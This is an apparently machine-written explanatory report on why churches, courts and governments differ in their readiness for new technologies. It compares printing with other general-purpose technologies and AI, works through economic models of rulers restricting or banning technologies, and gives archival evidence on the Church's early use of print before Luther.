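# Why institutions differ in their readiness for printing, other general-purpose technologies and AI

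## What institutional readiness means and why printing is the usual comparison

Institutional readiness is an institution's capacity to evaluate a new technology, adapt its own work to it, and govern its use by others. Churches, courts and governments have differed widely in this capacity, and the spread of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has given historians, economists and policymakers a new reason to ask why. Printing is the usual comparison because, within about a century of its appearance in Europe, many of the institutions that depended on written texts had to decide how to respond to it, and they chose very different responses.

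Those decisions are hard to explain by a general liking for new things or a general fear of them. The Ottomans learned of firearms in the 1380s, and within a few decades the Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, were using them. Yet the same state gave no official support to printing in Arabic script, in which its subjects wrote Ottoman Turkish, until the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz. In *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) use this contrast to argue against the view that religious conservatism explains the delay, since a generally conservative state should have been slow to adopt guns as well. A defender of that view could fairly reply that sacred texts and cannon are different matters, but the explanation would then depend on what a technology affects rather than on a society's attitude to novelty.

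The Catholic Church became printing's best-known censor, but the historian Andrew Pettegree found in *Print and the Reformation* (2017) that it was the printers' most reliable customer for the press's first seventy years.

### Institutions and their three capacities

In this report, an institution is a lasting organisation or profession with authority over others, such as a church, a court system, the legal profession or a government. Economists often use the word more broadly, for the rules and habits within which people act. The narrower definition makes it easier to identify who makes decisions.

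"Readiness" comes from engineering. In the 1970s the US space agency NASA began to develop technology readiness levels, a scale that now has nine steps, from the first idea for a device to its use in the field. Managers use it to judge how much risk remains before they approve a component. The scale rates the device and is of little use for assessing the people who will have to work with it. Webster and Gardner (2019), in *Aligning technology and institutional readiness*, found this gap while studying regenerative medicine, which uses living cells to repair or replace tissue. British policymakers had carefully considered regulation and payment for the new therapies, but had given little or no attention to what hospitals would need to change in order to deliver them. Webster and Gardner proposed institutional readiness as the complement to technology readiness. They preferred "institutional"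 to "organisational" because regulators, suppliers and partner bodies outside the hospital also affect whether a therapy is adopted. They also disliked the phrase "barriers to innovation" because it presents users as obstacles, when users often alter a technology in order to adopt it.

Readiness is easier to study when divided into three capacities. One is evaluating a technology, which means finding out what it can do, where it fails and what harm it might cause. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) cites the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, as the leading example, and warns that the technical information reaching many other governments may be months or even years out of date.

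Adapting one's own work means changing tasks, training and procedures so that the technology yields something useful. Management researchers use a related term, absorptive capacity. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) defines it for AI as the ability to recognise, assimilate, adapt and productively use what AI offers. This definition covers evaluation and adaptation but not power over other people's use.

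Governing use by others means deciding who may use the technology and for what, and then enforcing that decision. Inaction also has consequences. Nagar and Eaves describe how American social media platforms at first removed deepfakes, which are convincing AI-made fakes of real people, when someone reported them as copyright infringement, but not when someone reported them as a privacy violation. Specific laws covered the copyright complaint but not the privacy one, so laws written for other purposes ended up governing the new technology.

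Each of these capacities differs from general administrative strength. Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues (2026), in *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, distinguish a country's AI readiness (its skills, infrastructure, data and supporting institutions) from its ability to carry out policy and from the quality of its public services. The three tend to go together, but a government can have everything AI readiness requires and still use it badly.

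An institution can also be early in one capacity and late in another, as the Church was with the press. Clergy gave certificates of indulgence, which granted remission from punishment for sin, to people who had made a pious donation. The first dated text that survives from Gutenberg's press is one of these certificates, as Peter Stallybrass notes in *Printing and the Manuscript Revolution*. Clergy already issued them by hand, so a printed form with blanks for the name, date and place fitted easily into their work. Rome did not issue its general list of forbidden titles, the Index of Prohibited Books, until 1559, though Coşgel and colleagues mention the repression of books during the Spanish Inquisition of the 1490s. The late date is weak evidence that the Church was unable to make such a list sooner, because it had less reason to want one before Martin Luther's pamphlets began to circulate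 in 1517. Still, about a century separates its adoption of print from the Index, and a single score for its "readiness" would hide that gap. The Ottoman government came closer to the reverse order, restricting Arabic type early and using the press for its own business very late.

### How movable type worked, and what it did to the cost of a copy

A scribe copies every page by hand, so the hundredth copy of a book takes as much labour as the first. With movable type, most of the work came before the first copy was printed. In the method that became standard, a craftsman cut a letter in relief on the end of a steel punch, struck the punch into a piece of softer metal to leave a hollow, and fitted that piece into a mould. Molten metal poured into the mould hardened into a piece of type, and the same mould could produce thousands more. A compositor arranged the type into words and lines and locked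 the finished page into a frame. Workers then inked the type and pressed sheets of paper against it, one after another. After the print run, the compositor took the page apart and reused the type.

The difficult part of printing was making the metal for the type. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) describes a precise alloy of lead, tin and antimony that had to be hard, free of pores and resistant to corrosion, and had to keep its shape as it cooled. Gutenberg may not have mastered the whole process at once. A computer analysis of a papal document he printed in 1456 found hundreds of different versions of each letter, which suggests that he was still casting only a few at a time. Printers guarded the recipe, and the first known published instructions for casting type date from 1540. Until 1500, the knowledge travelled mainly with people. Nearly all the printers who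 founded presses across Europe were Germans, and most had learned the trade from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices.

Printing mattered because it spread the cost of preparing a book's type over many copies. Let *F* be that cost, *c* the cost of paper and presswork for each copy, and *s* the cost of copying the same book by hand. In a run of *n* copies, each printed copy costs *F*/*n* + *c*, while a handwritten copy costs *s* however many the scribe makes. Printing becomes cheaper once *n* is larger than *F*/(*s* − *c*), and each further copy widens the gap. According to Quillette's *From Incunables to iPhones* (2023), three men in the 1470s could print 300 copies of a book in three months, a job that would have taken a scribe three lifetimes. That is about a day's labour per printed copy. The magazine's rough comparison leaves out the equipment, which Dittmar estimates cost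 a printer who could not cast type between four and ten years of a craftsman's wages.

The same arithmetic explains why so many early printers failed. They paid for type, paper and labour before they sold anything, and the cost per copy was low only if they sold the whole run. Unsold books piled up, and Pettegree writes that most of these businesses ended in bankruptcy. The survivors relied on the church and the state for work. Indulgence certificates were ideal because each was a single sheet, printed on one side, for one client who paid cash. Institutions therefore kept printers in business as customers at a time when, according to Dittmar, hardly anyone was regulating the press.

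Dittmar estimates that the real price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, then declined only modestly until 1800. Later work by Dittmar and Skipper Seabold, summarised in Conversable Economist's *What Did Gutenberg's Printing Press Actually Change?* (2019), found that the raw price fell by 2.4 per cent a year for more than a hundred years, which compounds to a fall of about 70 per cent after fifty years and about 91 per cent after a hundred. The two estimates are close up to 1500 but differ afterwards. Some of the difference may come from changes in what printers were selling, because raw prices are not adjusted for them.

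In *Technological Change and the Market for Books* (2025), the economic historian Qiyi Zhao argues that the economics of the press favoured shorter, simpler books for poorer, less educated readers, and encouraged printers to offer different titles instead of competing over the same ones. Zhao therefore considers it a mistake to think of printing mainly as a cheaper way of making medieval books. Pettegree sees a similar shift but places it later, with Luther's short German pamphlets, after decades in which printers had mostly reissued medieval bestsellers. The distinction matters to a church or a government because cheaper copies for existing readers save money, whereas new readers with new kinds of books may come to rely less on the people who used to interpret texts for them.

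### From Gutenberg to the nineteenth century

East Asian printers had used carved wooden blocks for centuries before Gutenberg, and Korean printers had already cast movable metal type. The table traces the European technique, with dates mainly from Dittmar for Europe and from Coşgel and colleagues for the Ottoman Empire.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1446–1450 | Gutenberg establishes his press in Mainz |
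| 1480 | More than 110 presses are at work in Western Europe |
| 1493 | Jewish immigrants from Spain and Portugal open a Hebrew press in Istanbul |
| 1500 | 205 European cities have had a press |
| 1517–1521 | Luther's writings go through 615 editions by April 1521 |
| 1540 | The first known published instructions for casting type appear |
| 1559 | Rome issues the Index of Prohibited Books |
| 1560s | Armenians open a press in Istanbul |
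| 1706 | Christians in Aleppo begin printing in Arabic script |
| 1726–1729 | The sultan permits İbrahim Müteferrika to print in Ottoman Turkish, and the first book follows (some accounts date the permission to 1727) |
| 1802 | The Ottoman government lifts its ban on printing Islamic subjects |
| 1831 | The Ottoman government founds a press for its first official newspaper |

Printing remained uncommon in the Ottoman Empire even after it was permitted. According to *The Order and Disorder of Communication*, hand copying was the dominant way of reproducing texts there until the late nineteenth century, some three hundred years after print had become the main method in much of Western Europe.

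### Why AI invites the comparison

Economists who compare AI with older inventions usually rely on the idea of a general-purpose technology. *General Purpose Technologies* (1995), by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, gave the standard definition. Such a technology has uses across most of the economy, keeps improving, and, as it improves, makes invention more productive in the industries that use it.

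Printing fits this definition only in part. Merchants, lawyers, doctors, teachers and officials all bought printed books, and the press prompted innovation in other fields. Between 1480 and 1550, publishers issued hundreds of merchants' manuals and commercial arithmetics, which spread new methods of calculation and bookkeeping. But the definition also includes continuing improvement, and Dittmar describes printing technology as largely unchanged from 1500 to 1800.

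AI, by contrast, has improved very fast and has a short record. As of December 2026, frontier models, the most capable at a given time, can converse, analyse documents, write software and work as agents that carry out long tasks with computer tools and little supervision. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved mathematical theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. Developers' methods for making them behave as intended remain imperfect. Nagar and Eaves cite measurements by the research group METR in which the length of software task that AI can complete doubled about every seven months. Use has also spread quickly. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from a company that sells such models, puts the share of US employees using AI at work at 40 per cent, up from 20 per cent in 2023.

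This breadth is why AI is compared with earlier general-purpose technologies. INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?* describes a 2024 report in which a French government commission placed AI alongside electricity, information technology and the internet, and concluded that the gains would depend less on algorithms than on the institutions around them. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) adds a second category, the "invention in the method of invention", for technologies that change how research is done. Printing is the usual comparison for institutions, though electricity might seem the better match on purely economic grounds. Printing changed who could produce and circulate texts, and the authority of priests, judges and officials rests heavily on texts and their interpretation. AI affects the same work because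 it drafts, summarises and gives advice.

One objection to treating AI as a general-purpose technology, in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026), is that language models serve a small number of dominant languages and exclude much of the world's population, which makes the label doubtful. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to transform economies, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes the argument that this record may be a poor guide to systems that can accelerate their own adoption.

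### What could explain the differences

Five causes recur in explanations of why institutions respond so differently to a new technology: how much of their authority is at stake, what they expect to gain, whether they have the necessary skills and organisation, whether rivals will use the technology if they do not, and how hard it is to control. Researchers have tested these against several kinds of evidence. Economic models can show that a cause would be enough to produce a ban or a delay, but not that it did so in a given case. Archives hold edicts, petitions, printers' accounts and sometimes an official's stated reasons, but these records survive unevenly. Statistical studies can compare hundreds of cities at once, provided that researchers can separate the effects of printing from the advantages of the places printers chose. Records for steam, electricity, computers and the internet cover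 many more countries, but mostly count use among firms and households. The evidence on AI consists of national readiness scores, trials in schools and hospitals, and the rules that courts, religious bodies and governments have begun to write, and nearly all of it is only a few years old.

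## Economic models of why authorities accept, restrict or ban a technology

A ruler who lives on taxes should welcome anything that makes his subjects richer, so economists have long found bans on useful technologies puzzling. In each of their models, a ban occurs because someone with power over the decision would lose more from the technology than he would gain, so there is no need to assume that rulers are foolish or unusually pious. The models differ over who that person is and what he would lose. Under the theory of absorptive capacity, nobody has to lose, because an institution may fail to see what a technology is good for.

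### Revenue and legitimacy

Coşgel and colleagues designed their model to explain why the Ottomans took up firearms quickly and printing in Arabic script so late. It starts with a society that produces a surplus, S₀, using its existing technology. The ruler sets a tax rate, t, but loses a fraction δ of that tax to evasion, corruption and the cost of enforcement. He therefore keeps a share β₀ = (1 − δ)t of the surplus. If he demands 20 per cent and loses a quarter of that, β₀ is 15 per cent.

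Legitimacy, people's acceptance that a ruler has a right to their obedience, raises this share because willing subjects hide less. Rulers get it partly from legitimising agents, groups whose support makes subjects more willing to obey and pay. Soldiers provide that support through force, and clergy build loyalty by teaching that the ruler's demands are just.

Now a new technology arrives. Let θ stand for how much of it the ruler permits, with θ = 1 meaning none and higher values meaning more productive uses, up to a best use *b*. The surplus becomes S₀θ. The ruler's share also changes, to β₀e^(γθ), where γ measures the technology's effect on his legitimacy. For muskets γ is positive if better-armed soldiers find it easier to collect taxes. For a press that lets people study religion without a cleric, γ is negative. Multiplying the surplus by the share gives the ruler's revenue:

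R(θ) = β₀ · S₀ · θ · e^(γθ)

Differentiating with respect to θ shows what happens when he permits a little more:

R′(θ) = β₀ · S₀ · e^(γθ) · (1 + γθ)

Everything before the last bracket is positive, so revenue rises with θ while 1 + γθ is above zero and falls once it is below. If γ is positive or zero, revenue always rises with θ and the ruler permits everything. If γ is negative, revenue peaks at θ = −1/γ. When that peak lies at or beyond the best use *b* (γ ≥ −1/*b*), he permits everything. When it lies between 1 and *b*, he caps use at −1/γ. When γ is −1 or lower, any use costs him money, and he bans the technology.

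At θ = 1, when nobody uses the technology, the effective tax rate should be β₀, but the formula gives β₀e^γ. Dividing by e^γ corrects this without changing the ruler's choice, because it scales every option equally. The table applies this correction to a technology whose best use is θ = 3, so free use would triple the surplus. Revenue before the technology arrives is 100.

| Effect on legitimacy (γ) | Revenue with a ban (θ = 1) | Revenue with a cap at θ = 2 | Revenue with free use (θ = 3) | Ruler's choice |
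|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 100 | 164 | 201 | Free use |
| −0.5 | 100 | 121 | 110 | Cap at 2 |
| −1.2 | 100 | 60 | 27 | Ban |

A ruler can therefore tolerate some damage to his legitimacy. With γ at −0.2, his share of the surplus falls by a third, but the surplus is three times as large. With γ at −0.5, he limits the surplus to 200, when it could have been 300, to raise his own revenue by about a tenth. His subjects lose even more from the ban in the last row, but it is still his best option.

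The model ranks all uses of a technology by productivity, and a cap removes every use above a certain point. Censors seldom work that way. A government that bans heretical pamphlets but allows almanacs and law books is choosing by content, and the pamphlets need not be the most productive use of the press. Coşgel and colleagues write that European rulers permitted printing but regulated it, and they consider this consistent with their theory. Such regulation does fit the general idea of weighing revenue against legitimacy, but the equation would need a second dimension to represent selection by content.

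### The cost of control

Restrictions cost money to enforce. Officials have to inspect workshops, and the ruler may have to pay people to refrain from forbidden uses. Coşgel and colleagues add this cost, C(θ), to their model, so the ruler maximises his revenue minus C(θ). They let the cost rise or fall as he permits more, depending on the technology.

In the example above, with γ at −0.5, the cap brings in 11 more than free use. If policing the cap costs more than 11, the ruler lets everyone print, although he would still prefer a limit. With γ at −1.2, he would spend up to 73 to keep a ban in place. The cost of control can also affect which restriction he chooses. With γ at −0.8, the best cap (θ = 1.25) brings in 102, a ban 100 and free use 61. A cap may require officials to read every book, whereas a ban may require them only to look for a certain kind of type. If the cap costs over about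 2 more to enforce than the ban, the ruler chooses the ban.

Coşgel and colleagues apply this reasoning to the Ottoman Empire, arguing that outlawing a script was easier than judging individual titles. They also argue that printing was harder to control in Western Europe because a printer who got into trouble in one state could move to another.

*Political Legitimacy and Technology Adoption* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2011) presents a later version of the model, in which the ruler has two legitimising agents instead of one. Each agent has a weight, which reflects how much the ruler's legitimacy depends on it, and an effect, which is how much effectiveness it gains or loses when the technology arrives. Multiplying weight by effect for each agent and adding the results gives the overall percentage change in legitimacy for a 1 per cent improvement in technology. The ruler accepts the technology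 if this figure is above some negative threshold. Suppose the threshold is −0.4, the clergy have a weight of 0.6 and an effect of −1, and the technology does not affect the other agent. The total is −0.6 and the ruler refuses. If the clergy's weight later drops to 0.2 because he has come to rely on provincial notables, the total is −0.2 and he accepts, even though the press harms the clergy as much as before.

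### Fear of replacement

A ruler may worry more about staying in power than about his share of the taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, call this the political replacement effect: rulers block change that would make them easier to remove.

In their model, a ruler decides whether to adopt a technology that multiplies output by a factor *a* at no cost. His subjects then learn how costly it would be to replace him, and decide whether to do it. Any successor would adopt the technology at once. The cost of replacement varies at random, and it can be negative if the ruler is bad enough at his job. It is spread evenly over a range one unit wide. The range centres on *m* if the ruler has adopted the technology and on *km* if he has not. Here *m* measures his advantage as the incumbent, and *k*, which is at least 1, measures how much of that advantage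 adoption destroys. (Acemoglu and Robinson write γ for *k*, but it is not the γ of the legitimacy model.)

Subjects remove a ruler who has adopted the technology only if the cost of removing him is below zero, so he survives with probability ½ + *m*. They remove a ruler who has refused it if that cost is less than *a* − 1, the gain that a successor would bring, so he survives with probability ½ + *km* − (*a* − 1). Both probabilities are limited to between 0 and 1. Because output is *a* times as large after adoption, the ruler adopts if *a* times his chance of surviving adoption is at least his chance of surviving refusal.

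The next table takes a technology that raises output by 20 per cent (*a* = 1.2) and sets *k* at 4.

| Ruler's position | *m* | Chance of survival if he adopts | Chance of survival if he blocks | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly contested | 0 | 50% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.30 | Adopts |
| In between | 0.2 | 70% | 100% | 0.84 | 1.00 | Blocks |
| Secure | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.20 | 1.00 | Adopts |

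A strongly contested ruler adopts the technology because his subjects will probably remove him if he does not. A secure ruler also adopts it, because nothing can dislodge him and adoption brings him extra revenue. A ruler in between is safe as long as nothing changes, but adoption would put him at risk. With these numbers, he blocks the technology whenever *m* is between roughly 0.11 and 0.33.

A useful technology can make a ruler easier to remove. It may enrich his rivals, and the economic upheaval it causes may make unrest harder to predict. A ruler who knows which provinces are restless can concentrate his troops there, but one who does not know where trouble will start has to spread them thinly. His subjects cannot solve the problem by offering to compensate him, because he could not make them keep the promise once he had lost power.

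In Acemoglu and Robinson's extensions of the model, rulers are more likely to block a technology if their office brings income that does not grow with technology, such as feudal rents from land, because they have more to lose. A foreign threat makes blocking less likely, because a backward country is easier to invade.

Acemoglu and Robinson apply the theory to nineteenth-century industrialisation, and railways provide the clearest cases. The Habsburg emperor Francis I refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and the first line came only after he died in 1835. In Russia, they count a single line built under Nicholas I (reigned 1825–1855), whose government feared that railways would make revolutionary workers more mobile. After Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, Alexander II began building railways on a large scale. In Prussia, the authorities were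 suspicious of railways at first and the landowning nobility opposed factories in the east. Both attitudes softened after the 1848 revolution, once the landowners had allied with the industrialists and secured their political position. Britain's landed aristocracy, protected by the House of Lords, did not resist industry. Japan's rulers, who had tightly restricted foreign trade, turned to industrialisation after an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853.

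Industrial output per person in Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia diverged widely. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated it at 8, 7 and 6 respectively in 1800 and at 85, 32 and 20 in 1913, on a scale where Britain's output per person in 1900 is 100.

Acemoglu and Robinson rightly call their readings of these cases "necessarily speculative". They treat Britain's rulers as very secure and power in the nineteenth-century United States as highly contested. The theory predicts adoption in both situations, so it can fit any country that industrialised unless someone has measured its rulers' security beforehand. Russia's turn after 1856 is also ambiguous, because the defeat exposed a foreign threat and probably weakened the monarchy at home.

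The 2011 paper by Coşgel and colleagues explains Russia differently. The tsar depended on the landed nobility and the bureaucracy to govern and collect taxes, and before the war these were largely the same people. In one sample of civil service records from the mid-nineteenth century, half of the top officials owned at least 20 serfs. On this view, Russia accepted industry only in the last two decades of the century, after landowners had become less dominant in the bureaucracy. A foreign threat should change policy within a few years of the defeat, as it did with railways, while a change of personnel should take decades to have an effect, as it seems to have done with industry more broadly. Both effects may have been real. Officials also gave reasons that had little to do with power, including the cost of Russia's wars and the belief that the country's advantage lay in farming.

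There is statistical evidence for the replacement effect, but not for its role in decisions to accept or block a technology. *Testing the political replacement effect* (2012) examined 102 countries between 1980 and 2005 and found strong support for the predicted pattern, in which the governments in between change least. It measured market-oriented reform, which does not require new technology. *Technological Change and Political Turnover* examines whether rulers are right to fear new technology. When high-yielding crops reached India during the green revolution, farmers gained the means and motive to seek political representation. The study compares districts more and less suitable for the crops, before and after their introduction, and attributes to the crops a large part in the rise of farmers' opposition parties and the decline of the dominant party. Because the crops spread anyway, the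 Indian case is evidence that new technology can threaten rulers, but not that rulers block it for that reason.

### Vested interests

Opposition can also come from people whose skills a technology would make less valuable. Workers trained in older typesetting methods delayed computerised typesetting in several industrialised countries. *Choosing Not To Grow* (Krusell and Rios-Rull, 1992) uses this example to introduce a model in which a majority votes against its country's economic growth.

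In Krusell and Rios-Rull's model, people live for three periods. Anyone who spends the first two working with a particular technology can manage it in the third. Managers earn more when they can hire more young workers, and a newer technology draws the young away. In every period the whole population votes on whether to allow the next technology. Krusell and Rios-Rull computed an example with nine voters, three of each age, in which each technology was 2.2 times as productive as the last. The outcome depended on who had which skills at the start. Of 28 possible starting points, 12 led to continual growth and 16 to permanent stagnation. The opponents of new technology included people still training in the most recent one, because a newer one would draw away workers they could otherwise hire as managers.

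The published version, *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1996), reaches a less bleak result, a long cycle in which successful innovators gain enough influence to prohibit new technologies and innovation resumes only as they leave the economy. *For Sale* (Bridgman, Livshits and MacGee, 2004) also obtains cycles when it replaces voting with lobbying by skilled workers. Because such similar assumptions can produce either a delay of a generation or a permanent one, these models are a poor guide to how long resistance will last.

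Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that economic losses are the main obstacle. They argue that a group strong enough to block a technology could let it in and use the same power to claim some of the proceeds. British landowners accepted industrialisation even though it hurt land values, because they expected to keep their political power. Krusell and Ríos-Rull reach a different conclusion because voters in their model cannot trade votes or receive payments in return for accepting change, so those who would lose from it have no reason to give way. That assumption seems realistic for a trade whose members could lose their livelihood within a few years and have little reason to trust a government's promises, but less so for an aristocracy that writes the tax laws.

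Comin and Hobijn (2009), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, tested whether vested interests affect the spread of new technologies. A technology that replaces a close predecessor is likely to face opposition from people with a stake in the older one. If lobbies matter, political institutions that make it easier or harder to put up barriers should have more effect on these technologies than on those without a close predecessor. Comin and Hobijn found a large difference of this kind in records of 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries. The result makes it difficult to dismiss vested interests, although it comes from country-level data and does not identify who lobbied whom. Printing did have a close predecessor, the hand copying of books.

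### Absorptive capacity

The models so far assume that decision-makers understand how a technology will affect them. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) consider firms that may lack this understanding, and argue that a firm's ability to recognise and use outside knowledge depends mostly on what it already knows. In one study they cite, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they better understood the underlying concepts.

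An organisation's capacity is more than the sum of its members' knowledge. Many organisations rely on gatekeepers, who follow outside developments and explain them to colleagues, but gatekeepers are of little use if those colleagues lack the background to understand them. Shared knowledge helps members communicate, but too much of it leaves everyone ignorant of the same things. Hiring consultants or new specialists helps less than managers hope, because newcomers do not know the organisation's routines and needs, and can learn much of this only by working there.

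Early neglect can therefore be hard to reverse. An organisation that has not invested in a field misses signs that the field is becoming important, so it sees no reason to invest. By the time it notices, catching up costs more. Cohen and Levinthal call this lockout and point out that it can happen even when each decision is sensible, because an organisation needs some absorptive capacity to judge how much it should have.

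Cohen and Levinthal's evidence comes from companies, and their statistical analysis covers how much firms spend on research, not whether they adopt a given invention. Applying their idea to a church or a court is an extrapolation. It may apply even more strongly there, because they expect that organisations with little capacity will look for alternatives only after a visible failure, such as falling profits, and a court doesn't make profits. Skill-based accounts of how technologies spread between countries use similar reasoning, and in earlier work, Comin and Hobijn list education and experience with previous technologies among the strongest influences on the speed of adoption.

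### Telling the five drivers apart

The five drivers of readiness come from these theories. Most of the theories can explain why an institution was slow, so a delay alone is weak evidence for any one of them. They are easier to tell apart in cases where their predictions differ.

| Driver | Where it appears in the theories | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|---|
| Authority at stake | The effect on legitimacy (γ); fear of replacement | The institution restricts uses that weaken its standing even if they would pay, and relents when it finds support elsewhere |
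| Expected gain | The growth in surplus; the incomes of skilled workers | Uptake follows prices and demand, and a technology with little to offer goes unused without a ban |
| Skills and organisation | Absorptive capacity | Institutions that want the technology, and are free to use it, still make little of it |
| Competition | Foreign threats | Policy changes soon after a rival's success or a defeat |
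| Cost of control | C(θ) | Restrictions lapse when evasion becomes easier, even though the authority still objects |

Competition here means pressure from rivals who may use the technology first. The contest for power inside a country belongs under "authority at stake", because it determines how much a ruler risks by allowing change. Vested interests belong mainly under "expected gain", because they concern losses to particular people. When those people are the institution's officials, as with Russia's landowning bureaucrats, a threat to their income is hard to distinguish from a threat to their authority.

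If nobody in a city printed a book for a century, its ruler may have banned the press, it may have had too few readers to support one, or nobody there may have known how to cast type. The absence of books doesn't show which explanation is right, but other records can help. A rejected petition from a would-be printer suggests that a ban mattered, because someone had the skill to print and hoped to profit from it. Imports of printed books suggest that there was demand. If presses multiply within a few years of a ban ending, the ban was probably the main obstacle, whereas a long delay suggests a lack of demand or skills.

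The drivers also affect one another. Rivalry between states gives a ruler a reason to adopt a technology, and it makes printing harder to control because printers can move to a rival state. An institution with more skilled staff may expect a larger gain simply because it understands the technology better. A study that measures only one driver is therefore likely to attribute some of the other drivers' effects to it.

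### The difficulty of measuring γ

No one has measured γ for any ruler. Coşgel and colleagues infer it from history, which may include the very decision they want to explain. If we infer that γ was very low because a sultan banned printing, and higher because a French king allowed it, γ will fit every case but can't explain why the rulers decided differently.

The Ottoman state's acceptance of firearms is a weaker outside check on the model than intended, because muskets arm rebels as well as tax collectors. Coşgel and colleagues themselves mention that the central government wanted to limit the spread of weapons in the countryside. The assumption that firearms helped tax collection looks obvious mainly because the state adopted them. The 2011 paper shows how loosely a narrative can constrain the values assigned to such effects. It describes the press as indirectly increasing the Ottoman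 military's effectiveness at collecting taxes, and on the next page as decreasing it. The first statement is probably a slip, because the argument depends on the second, but the paper has no data that would show which is right.

The model also assumes that the ruler knows γ or, in the 2011 version, at least its sign. A ruler deciding within a few decades of Gutenberg could not have learned from the Reformation, which had not yet happened. He may have seen a threat that later events confirmed, or he may have given printing little thought. Cohen and Levinthal's work suggests taking the second possibility seriously.

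Researchers could avoid this circular reasoning by estimating each ruler's dependence on the clergy from evidence that predates the press, such as who staffed his courts, collected his taxes and preached in his name. They could then check whether the most dependent rulers were the ones who later restricted printing. Western Europe would be a good place to try this because, as Coşgel and colleagues acknowledge, the Church's value to rulers varied considerably between states.

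## Archival evidence: the church and governments in Latin Europe

Edicts, contracts, official accounts and lists of early printed books can show when an institution began to pay for printing and when it began to restrict it, but they rarely show what a ruler was thinking. In Latin Europe, the lands where Christians recognized the pope's authority before the Reformation, the Church paid for printing for a generation before it tried to control it. Several governments also paid for printing before they tried to control it.

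### The Church as customer

According to Pettegree, half of the books printed between 1450 and 1520 were full or partial editions of biblical texts, sermons, service books and devotional works. Lay people also bought prayer books, so the Church's own demand is easier to see in indulgence campaigns. The organisers needed copies of the papal bull (a sealed decree) that authorised the campaign, instructions for confessors, sermons, advertisements and thousands of certificates for donors.

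Certificates and government ordinances spared printers the usual risk of unsold books. Orders for certificates soon grew. Stallybrass reports that Gutenberg interrupted work on his Bible to print 2,000 indulgences in 1454–55. In 1480 an Augsburg printer produced 20,000 certificates, and in 1499–1500 Johann Luschner printed 142,950 for the monastery of Montserrat in Spain. Printers competed fiercely for the right to do this work. The Church needed clerks to fill in the blanks on the certificates.

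Much of this happened without direction from Rome. In a chapter of *Print and Power in Early Modern Europe (1500–1800)*, edited by Lamal, Cumby and Helmers (2021), Margaret Meserve counted the editions of documents issued in each pope's name. The papal chancery, which drew up the pope's documents, presumably ordered the editions printed in Rome. Local clergy and indulgence sellers ordered most of the others.

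| Pope | Reign | Editions printed in Rome | Editions printed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pius II | 1458–1464 | 0 | 10 |
| Paul II | 1464–1471 | 14 | 4 |
| Sixtus IV | 1471–1484 | 51 | 231 |
| Innocent VIII | 1484–1492 | 54 | 134 |
| Alexander VI | 1492–1503 | 25 | 34 |
| Julius II | 1503–1513 | 94 | 84 |

(For Julius II, the Rome column includes two other cities in the papal states.)

Before 1500, most of the Roman editions were rule books for officials or announcements of jubilee years. Popes used print for politics only occasionally. In June 1478 Sixtus IV excommunicated Lorenzo de' Medici, the ruler of Florence, after a papal-backed plot against the Medici failed. Officials posted the bull on the doors of St Peter's, as was traditional, and printed copies appeared in Rome within five days. Julius II regularly used print for politics. Meserve counts 59 editions of his political bulls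 from Roman presses and 33 from presses abroad, some of them in German, French or Italian.

The papal chancery was therefore an experienced user of print before Luther became known, although it had adopted print later than its own local staff. Expected gain is a more likely reason for the delay than lack of skill. An indulgence seller needed thousands of identical certificates, while the chancery had a working system of scribes and messengers and little reason to change it until Julius wanted to win over a wider public. Lack of skill is unlikely because German printers were working in Rome from the late 1460s and would have welcomed the business.

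### How the Church's printers came to work for Luther

In 1515 the papacy offered an indulgence to pay for rebuilding St Peter's, and many of Germany's leading printers shared in the printing. Melchior Lotter of Leipzig published the manual for confessors. Silvan Otmar in Augsburg, Adam Petri in Basel and Friedrich Peypus in Nuremberg printed certificates or related texts. Pettegree notes that four years later all four were printing for Luther.

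Lotter changed customers more for profit than because he had converted. In 1518 he published the first Catholic attack on Luther, by the indulgence preacher Johann Tetzel, and two editions of Rome's condemnation of Luther's teaching on indulgences. In 1519 he made an agreement with Luther and sent his son to open a second press in Wittenberg, with better type than the town had ever had. Wittenberg's only printer at the time was a devoted supporter of Luther, but his work was crude and very slow.

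Wittenberg was an unlikely place for a publishing industry because it was small and far from the main centres of trade. Its professors sent their more ambitious books to printers in Leipzig. Between 1502 and 1516, five printers in succession produced 123 books in Wittenberg, about eight a year. Between 1517 and 1546, the year of Luther's death, the town's printers produced at least 2,721, or about 90 a year. Pettegree estimates that they printed about three million copies of these books. Luther wrote a third of the titles, and his colleagues and followers wrote another fifth.

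The Church had helped keep skilled printers in business, but its only influence over them was the prospect of more orders. Printers could use the same type and presses to produce indulgences and attacks on them, and Luther's attacks found buyers. In the three years after his Ninety-Five Theses of 1517, which criticised the sale of indulgences, he published 65 original works, about half of them under eight pages long. A traveller could take one copy to another city, where a printer could reset the text and have it on sale in two days. Officials could seize a cartload of books in one city without stopping printers in the next. European History Online's *The Wittenberg Reformation as a Media Event* estimates that printers produced 2.4 million copies of about 2,400 pamphlets in 1524 alone.

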